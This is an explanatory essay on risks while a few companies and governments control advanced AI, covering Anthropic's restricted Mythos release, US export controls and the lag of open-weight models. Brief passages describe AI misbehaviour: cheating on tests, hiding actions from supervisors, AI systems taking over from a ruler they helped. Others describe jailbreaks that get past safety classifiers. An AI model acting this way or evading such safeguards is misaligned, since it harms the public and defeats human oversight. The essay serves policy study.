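# Risks during the transition to advanced AI controlled by a small group of actors

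## What is the transition to advanced AI, and who are the few who control it?

The transition to advanced AI is the period when artificial intelligence has become capable enough to change who holds power, but laws, institutions and rival powers have not yet adjusted. The systems are mostly large models that a handful of companies train at great expense. They write software, do research and work through long tasks with little supervision. For at least part of the transition, a few companies, governments or individuals may be the only ones able to use the strongest systems, which is known as exclusive access. People who study transition risks want to know what could go wrong during this period, and how much of the danger comes from so few actors having control.

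### When it starts and when it ends

The transition period runs from the first AI able to shift the balance of power until such AI is either widely available or governed by settled arrangements. The post-transition outcome is the lasting state of the world that follows, including who rules, whether people can still correct their AI systems, and who gets the gains from AI. If the only company with a strong hacking model uses it to rob banks, that is a harm of the transition period. If the company's chief executive uses the model to found a dictatorship that later generations cannot remove, most of the loss is part of the outcome, even though its cause lies in the transition period.

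Neither the start nor the end of the transition period has a clear date. The start is hard to date because the definition depends on AI's effects. The same is true of an older term, "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) applies to AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody can be sure that a system meets such a test until the change is under way. The transition period may well begin before transformative AI arrives, since a shift in the balance of power takes much less than an industrial revolution, but the same difficulty applies.

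The end of the transition is even vaguer, because an ability can exist long before most people have it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment and from wider social change. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look late, but the 69-year gap between them is more useful. The study reports that the wording of the questions shifts answers by ten to fifteen years, so wording alone cannot explain the gap.

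*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices customers pay have fallen faster. On these numbers, cost alone will not keep a given ability exclusive for long. But in a contest, such as attack and defence in computer security, an actor needs a better system than its opponent, as the report acknowledges. An ability that has become cheap for everyone may be of little help against an actor with a newer one.

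There may also be more than one transition. Genewein and colleagues think a series of large changes is more likely than a single step. *Cyborg Periods*, a post from the ACS research group, describes the change field by field. Each field starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform machines. It may then enter a "cyborg" period, when people working with AI outperform either alone, and later an AI period, when the human contribution is negligible. Chess and go have gone through all three periods, while leading a company had barely begun to change when the post appeared. If this is right, the transition can start at different times in software security and political strategy, and the order in which fields change could matter a good deal.

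### Why danger can come before general human-level AI

AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". Genewein and colleagues list a recent AI run that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system under much of the internet. Each flaw could let an ordinary user of a machine take control of it. In the same year, robots managed 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Abilities can also be uneven within a single field. The

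same paper reports a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times higher than human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32. Those scores are old and the balance has surely shifted since, as it has for many of the human advantages the paper reviews. But there is little sign that AI abilities are becoming even.

An AI that beats top experts in a few decisive fields but is ordinary elsewhere could shift the balance of power before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The risk could therefore begin before AGI, the milestone people commonly wait for. Open Philanthropy made this point in 2016, giving the example of software that could greatly expand surveillance by reading large amounts of data without human analysts. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial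 Intelligence* (2019) went further and judged that anyone with enough money could already carry out widespread surveillance, so whether authoritarian governments used it to end dissent would depend more on politics than on technology.

Some fields are decisive for fairly obvious reasons. An AI that finds software flaws faster than others can repair them lets whoever controls it break into the systems of banks, power grids and armies. One that does weapons research could let a small team do work that used to require a national laboratory, and one that excels at persuasion could win over officials or voters. Skill at AI research harms nobody directly, but it produces better AI, which can then improve in all the other fields.

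People disagree about how much power a single narrow ability gives its holder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), perhaps the fullest study of how a small group could use AI to take over a state, assumes systems that surpass top experts in several such fields at once, and describes the AI of April 2025 as far short of this. Being good at breaking into computer systems, for example, is not enough to run a country. Uneven abilities can also help people. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith places much of his hope in AI systems with lopsided abilities that fall short of full superintelligence but are good enough at safety research, coordination and advice to help people through the rest of the transition.

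### Few companies, few people, few governments

"The few" can mean several things, and arguments about transition risk often slide between them.

Counted as companies, the few are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest public models in late 2026. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind.

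If the few are governments, they are probably the United States and China. Neither needs to build a model itself, because a state can direct, buy from or take over the companies in its territory. A few companies also dominate the hardware that AI depends on, so a government with power over one of them has some power over everyone else's AI. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

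The few can also be people inside one company or agency, and this is where advanced AI differs most from earlier technology. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader who needs that many people has to keep them willing. Davidson and colleagues make a rough estimate of the AI workforce that might replace them. They take a forecast that the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and divide it by estimates of the human brain's operations per second, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is equivalent to between one million and ten billion workers, provided that AI is by then as efficient as the brain. That is a big assumption and the range is extremely wide, but even the low end is more than seven times the Manhattan Project's peak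 workforce.

Control can be concentrated in one of these senses but not in another. Five rival companies might each be controlled by one person, while a single national project might have a dozen independent overseers. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is significantly higher with a sole leading project, but still serious with several, since executives or officials could exploit their position in any of them.

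### Who decides at Anthropic

To go public in November 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had to disclose who controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect a majority of the board and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A separate holding company, owned by seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors, but no claim on profits.

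*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, one of them subject to a further approval, and the general vote elects three. The trust has five places, one of them empty at the time of the listing, and its trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. So eleven people, seven founders and four trustees, can fill the whole board. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's. This implies that four founders in agreement are enough to direct it. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have been in the holding company for 90 days. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported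 that the filing leaves out Mann, whom the company still considers a co-founder.

Outside investors have little say in the company. According to Zinner, Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock, but none of their shares carry a general vote. They and other suppliers have contractual rights over financing and rent, though Zinner notes that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

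It is harder to judge whether the trust is a real check. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by its lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents it as a group of experts in AI and ethics that would gain power over the board with time. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He has a point, since the four sitting trustees are a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Votes also give only indirect control over who may use a model before its release, because directors appoint the executives who decide this day to day.

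### Three ways to hold a capability

A developer can keep a strong new model for internal deployment, meaning that only its own staff and AI agents use it. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, let alone what it can do. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them, and expects access to the best models to narrow further if those models become more dangerous or competition weakens.

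Gated release gives approved users, such as security firms or government agencies, access to a model. More people can then test the model and use it defensively, but the developer, or a government pressuring it, decides who gets access.

The remaining option is to release two versions, one for the public with safeguards, such as refusals and filters on dangerous requests, and one for approved users without them. Nearly everyone then gets the ordinary abilities, and the dangerous ones are limited to approved users and anyone who gets around the safeguards. Restricted access was first used in practice in 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos models are the main case.

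Under all of these arrangements, the developer's own staff can still have the unrestricted model, so gated release and paired versions add holders without removing the small group within the developer.

### Why control concentrates

Cost is the most visible cause. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale, by Zinner's figures. It had roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within twelve months. A newcomer would need backers willing to invest on a similar scale before it had a product to sell. Talent is another cause, though it is harder to quantify. People learn to run the largest training projects mainly by working on them, and only companies with the necessary computers have such projects.

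Security concerns also keep control of AI in a few hands, and this cause is harder to object to because the concerns are legitimate. A model that finds software flaws is worth stealing, and it is harder to steal when fewer people have access to it. Davidson and colleagues expect chief executives or officials to ask for exclusive access on these grounds. Outsiders may struggle to tell, at least for a while, whether a leader is restricting a model out of caution or to gain an advantage.

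AI could also speed up its maker's own research. If better AI does better AI research, progress could feed on itself, and the resulting rapid rise in capability is called an intelligence explosion. Its effect on rivals depends on the shape of the growth. Under exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, so a company six months behind stays behind by the same ratio. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with capability, so the same six-month lag becomes a widening gap. Genewein and colleagues take the hyperbolic case seriously but expect frictions to slow the growth at some point, and they say nobody knows where. Developers are pursuing AI that improves AI despite this uncertainty. Mowshowitz, who calls this "closing the loop", considers it Anthropic's core business plan and says the company warns in the filing that it will lose to rivals without it.

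80,000 Hours lists several forces that work against this concentration. Progress may come to depend less on huge training runs and more on letting models think for longer, which more firms could afford. The intelligence explosion may fizzle or never happen, which would give laggards time to catch up. Strong competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models instead of keeping them for themselves. Of the causes of concentration, cost and security are already observable. The feedback from AI research is the one that could turn a modest lead into a lasting one, but it is also the least certain.

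### What could go wrong

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system might only cheat on a test of its own software, or it might hide its actions from the people who supervise it.

Loss of control means that people cannot correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Carlsmith uses the phrase only for the extreme case, in which such systems become the dominant actors on the planet, and he excludes power that people hand over willingly.

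Misuse is when someone uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as theft, sabotage or building a weapon. It can happen even when the system works correctly.

Power concentration means that a small group gains great and unchecked power over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs call it extreme when AI lets the group acquire the power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes too entrenched to reverse. Davidson and colleagues point out that better alignment would not rule this out, since an AI that faithfully follows instructions may be following those of one person. They also consider the case in which the new ruler is wrong about the AI's loyalty, where the seizure of power might work for a time, until the AI systems took over from the person they had helped.

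## What happened when the strongest models of 2026 were held back from the public?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Only Anthropic and about fifty approved organisations could use it. Anthropic made this decision itself, but within ten weeks the US government was also deciding who could use the company's models.

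### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, mainly because of its ability to find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI had surpassed all but the most skilled humans at this work. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws, many of them critical, that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs, where automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

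Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the model. First, it expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some might release such a model without precautions. It wanted the makers of widely used software to find and fix flaws in their products before that happened. Second, it had no safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse of a public version. It meant the restriction to be temporary from the start, and its stated aim was to offer models of this class to everyone once the safeguards existed.

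The programme for approved users, Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all of them American: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, when the public did not yet know it existed.

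On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group mostly lacked. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

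In April, a group of outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview without authorization, with the help of a contractor's access, though Fortune (2026) relayed that they had not used the model for attacks.

Only Anthropic and its partners could examine Mythos, and outsiders disagreed about the company's motives for restricting it. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for giving the industry time to prepare. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

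Schneier's denial goes too far. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla had also fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. The Firefox comparison is loose, since the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The institute's tests are better evidence, because the tasks were the same for every model and no earlier model had completed both.

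### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, as an upgrade. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to be overcautious, so they also caught many harmless requests, and most questions about biology went to the older model.

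Users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards with unusual prompts, a technique known as jailbreaking. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous ones. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards without finding one, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch an attacker first.

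The public waited nine weeks for most of Mythos Preview's abilities. The ability that had caused the restriction remained available only to approved users.

### The June export controls

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a US export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

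The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had heard only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic complied, but objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process.

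The report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, which is both a Glasswing partner and a large shareholder in Anthropic. They had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when tested, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the government stopped a model over something that customers of Anthropic's competitors could still do all month. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but it named the models it had tested, so the government and Amazon could repeat the check.

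Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after almost three weeks without it. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government. They could probably still use older models such as Mythos Preview, since the directive did not cover those.

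The conditions were fairly general. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

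Anthropic published a more specific list of its own. It would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would promptly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

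The episode suggests that the small group in control includes governments as well as AI companies. In April, Anthropic decided who could use its strongest model, though no law required it to restrict anyone. In June, a government department sent a letter that within hours overrode the company's decision about access for the public, its customers and part of its own workforce. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed AI of its own. Their concern was reasonable because a European hospital or power company that depended on Fable 5 had no say in the decision and no warning of it.

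### OpenAI's restricted release

OpenAI already had a programme for approved users, Trusted Access for Cyber, when this happened. OpenAI checks the identity of people who do defensive security work and then lets them use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. It also has a variant for this work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The public can use GPT-5.5 too, unlike the model in the first stage of Glasswing.

GPT-5.6 was closer to the Mythos case. The White House asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners while officials built a framework for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI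 releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it had not expected the government to approve each customer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly that the process was not optimal. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Google was a partner in Glasswing, so it was using a restricted model from Anthropic, a competitor, to find flaws in its own software. Companies rarely lend a rival their best product before selling it to anyone else, and Anthropic's decision to do so suggests that it took the danger to shared software seriously.

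### Wider access from August to November

Anthropic widened access to the unrestricted versions in several steps. On 21 August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for finding and fixing flaws in code, and said the model would soon be in its partners' security tools too. This differed from adding members to an access list, because a security team can benefit from a model inside a product without having free use of the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

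Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable was again available to everyone and Mythos to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its list of partners with three levels of access, for which qualifying security professionals could apply. It moved existing Glasswing members into a level called Specialized Access. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 followed in November.

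By then restricted access had become a routine part of Anthropic's model releases. The company at first chose the organisations itself and later let them apply, which is fairer to those it had not thought of, though it still sets the criteria.

### What the head start achieved

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners in the programme had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 rated high or critical. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

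The figures for open-source software are more informative because outside reviewers checked a large sample. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 projects, and it rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and agreed with the severity rating for 1,094, or 62%. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious flaws. The raw count is therefore much too high, but a tool that is right this often is still extremely useful.

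Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%) of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Schneier was suspicious that so few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking to be trusted. Both have reasonable explanations. The industry's convention allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, most of the reports were recent, and publishing details of an unfixed flaw helps attackers. In April, Anthropic had also published cryptographic hashes of many unfixed flaws. These are short fingerprints of the written details that will let others confirm later that the company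 had the details when it claimed to. Still, Schneier was right that outsiders could not check the totals at the time, and Anthropic did not say how many of its partners' ten thousand flaws had been fixed.

A comparison in Anthropic's update suggests that the model was no longer the limiting factor. In three weeks, business customers used the weaker, publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code. These flaws were not necessarily as serious as the 530, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the businesses could fix their own code at once, while each open-source report had to be checked, disclosed and then handled by a busy maintainer. Exclusive access to a better model does little to speed up those steps. More maintainers, or more money for the existing ones, might have helped as much as a longer head start.

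Fixing did speed up later in the year. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Glasswing's contribution is hard to separate out, since by then many people were using other capable models for the same work.

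Large American technology companies, a bank and the users of their products benefited first. If only 50 organisations can have such a model, the makers of shared software are a sensible choice, because a fix in a widely used browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it. For most of the partners added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

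Many others were left out, however. Power and water companies had to wait until June. So did most organisations outside the United States, and the June directive then interrupted their access to the newer model. Firms and public bodies that run old or custom-made software gained little from fixes to other people's code. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 members in June were at most one in a thousand of these, so it could directly meet only a small part of the need. Whether Anthropic should have moved faster depends on the general arguments for wide and narrow access.

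Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The argument for the restriction is fairly convincing for software, because once people have fixed a flaw and installed the fix, an attacker with an equally good model cannot use it. A short period of exclusive access can therefore give lasting protection against those flaws. Most of the other abilities that could shift the balance of power do not work like this. If a company had a model that was exceptionally good at persuasion, lending it to 200 organisations for nine weeks would not make voters any harder to persuade afterwards. A model that is exceptionally good at AI research extends its holder's lead, and there may be nothing others can patch in response.

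We also can't learn much from this case about a holder with bad intentions. Anthropic announced its model, shared it with rivals and paid outside firms to check the results. A company or government that wanted to use such a model against others would have kept it secret. That is possible at least for a short time, since the model was in use for several weeks before 7 April.

### The autumn attacks and the PHP emergency

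When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months. The first serious test of what happens when many people have strong tools came slightly sooner than that and involved other developers' models.

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws were still there after six months of Glasswing, and the need to fix four release lines, 8.2 to 8.5, suggests that they had been there for some time.

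OpenAI presented this as a success in which AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes came out, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw such attempts too. Both accounts can be true if defenders found the flaws first and an attacker then learned of them, or found them independently, while the maintainers were still preparing the fixes. In that case, the defenders would have lost much of their lead during the repair.

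Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was meanwhile watching for a rise in attacks. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation. But on 24 November, the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, in a blog post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

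Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers take software that security testers built to let AI agents probe a system, and connect it to a cheap open-weight model or to a stronger model through an illegal reseller. The agents then search exhaustively for a way in, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The agents are fairly easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warned that later versions might be harder to detect.

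The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The rise in attacks is not good evidence that cheap models had caught up with Mythos Preview or that the head start was over. A much weaker model can find a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection in minutes, even if it could not discover a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system. The resellers are also a problem for restricted access, because a developer that sells to approved customers has to worry about whom those customers sell to.

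Glasswing and the autumn attackers therefore mostly focused on different weaknesses. Anthropic's partners were repairing code that millions of people share, while the attackers were looking for organisations that had been careless with their own systems. Holding Mythos Preview back for longer would probably have done little for those organisations. They needed to change their passwords, close unused connections and install updates, none of which required access to an AI model. They may not have long to do it. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, addressed to all organisations.

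## How long does a period of exclusive access last, and how is its danger measured?

For about seven months, only a few companies controlled a model as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June upgrade of Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks, though neither model could complete the institute's hardest one. On these tests, Moonshot caught up with the June model in five months, slightly sooner than Anthropic had expected.

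The danger of a period of exclusive access depends on what happens during it, so knowing that it lasts seven months is not enough to measure the danger. People have described these periods in quite different ways.

### The acute risk period and the time of perils

Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, use the term "acute risk period". It starts when somebody could build an AI capable of wiping out humanity and ends when nobody can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI used to expect it to end through a "pivotal act", in which one developer uses a limited, well-controlled AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's deliberately unrealistic example was destroying the world's AI chips. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development.

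This definition ties the end of the period to a fall in danger, which is more useful than a date, but it leaves out who is in charge afterwards. Suppose a company could stop all other AI development in the world, the most extreme form of exclusive access. The acute risk period would end the day it did so, but the transition period would continue until settled arrangements governed that company's AI.

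The "time of perils" is much longer than a period of exclusive access and may last for centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase in 1994 for the age in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to avoid doing so, and the philosopher Toby Ord has since defended a similar idea. The dangers of this age include nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, has criticised how people use this idea to argue that reducing today's risks is enormously valuable. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever. It would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely raises that to five, and the gain would also be one century if the risk were 2% or 50%. So a high risk today does not make today's safety work astronomically valuable unless the risk later falls to a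 very low level and stays there. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this, such as growing wisdom or the settlement of other planets, are too weak.

Given his argument, it is fair to ask anyone who calls the transition a uniquely dangerous time why the danger would fall once it is over. But the argument does not show that the next few years are safe, and it has little to do with how many people control AI.

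### Risks that grow with time and risks that don't

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided risks by how they depend on time. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer that condition lasts, as the risk of an asteroid strike does for a planet without defences. A step risk comes from making a particular change, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

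Some of the risk from exclusive access grows with time, because each month that a few companies hold a dangerous model is another month in which somebody could steal it or an executive could decide to abuse it. Exclusive access also brings risk from single steps, such as handing AI research over to AI systems for the first time, where the danger depends mostly on how well people have prepared.

Suppose the hazard, meaning the chance each month that somebody steals the model and causes a catastrophe, is a constant 1%. This number is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. The chance that such a catastrophe happens at some point during the period is 1 − exp(−hazard × time). Over 24 months, this is 1 − exp(−0.24), or about 21%. Halving the period to 12 months nearly halves the risk, to 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

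Suppose the company also faces a step risk when it lets AI systems run its research at the end of the period. If this step has a 10% chance of ending in disaster after 24 months of preparation, the chance of getting through both dangers is 0.79 × 0.90, or about 71%. If the company takes the same step after 12 months, with less preparation and a 20% chance of disaster, the chance is 0.89 × 0.80, again about 71%. In this example, hurrying helps only if it adds less than ten percentage points to the step risk.

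Bostrom's distinction doesn't include numbers, and a constant hazard is a simplification because the monthly danger probably rises as the model's holders get further ahead of everyone else. Anyone who wants to make the period shorter or longer should still be able to say which risks they expect to be state risks, and I suspect many arguments about timing are mainly disagreements about that.

### The adaptation buffer and the lag of open-weight models

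Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, is more hopeful about this period. She calls it an "adaptation buffer", the time between when an ability first appears at the leading companies and when it spreads to everyone else. The ability will eventually spread because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling, so society should use the time to prepare. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this for software flaws.

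The idea of a buffer leaves out what the first holders might do in the meantime. It also assumes that people know about the ability and can prepare for it. Its great advantage is that researchers can roughly measure the buffer by comparing open-weight models with older closed ones.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 when Moonshot released it in April, which put it between GPT-5.1 (150) and Gemini 3 Pro (153), both released the previous November.

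AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, covers only computer security. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and let them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute puts more weight on the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks, and these had no active defenders. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, makes a similar comparison using Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

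| Source | What it compares | Time of measurement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
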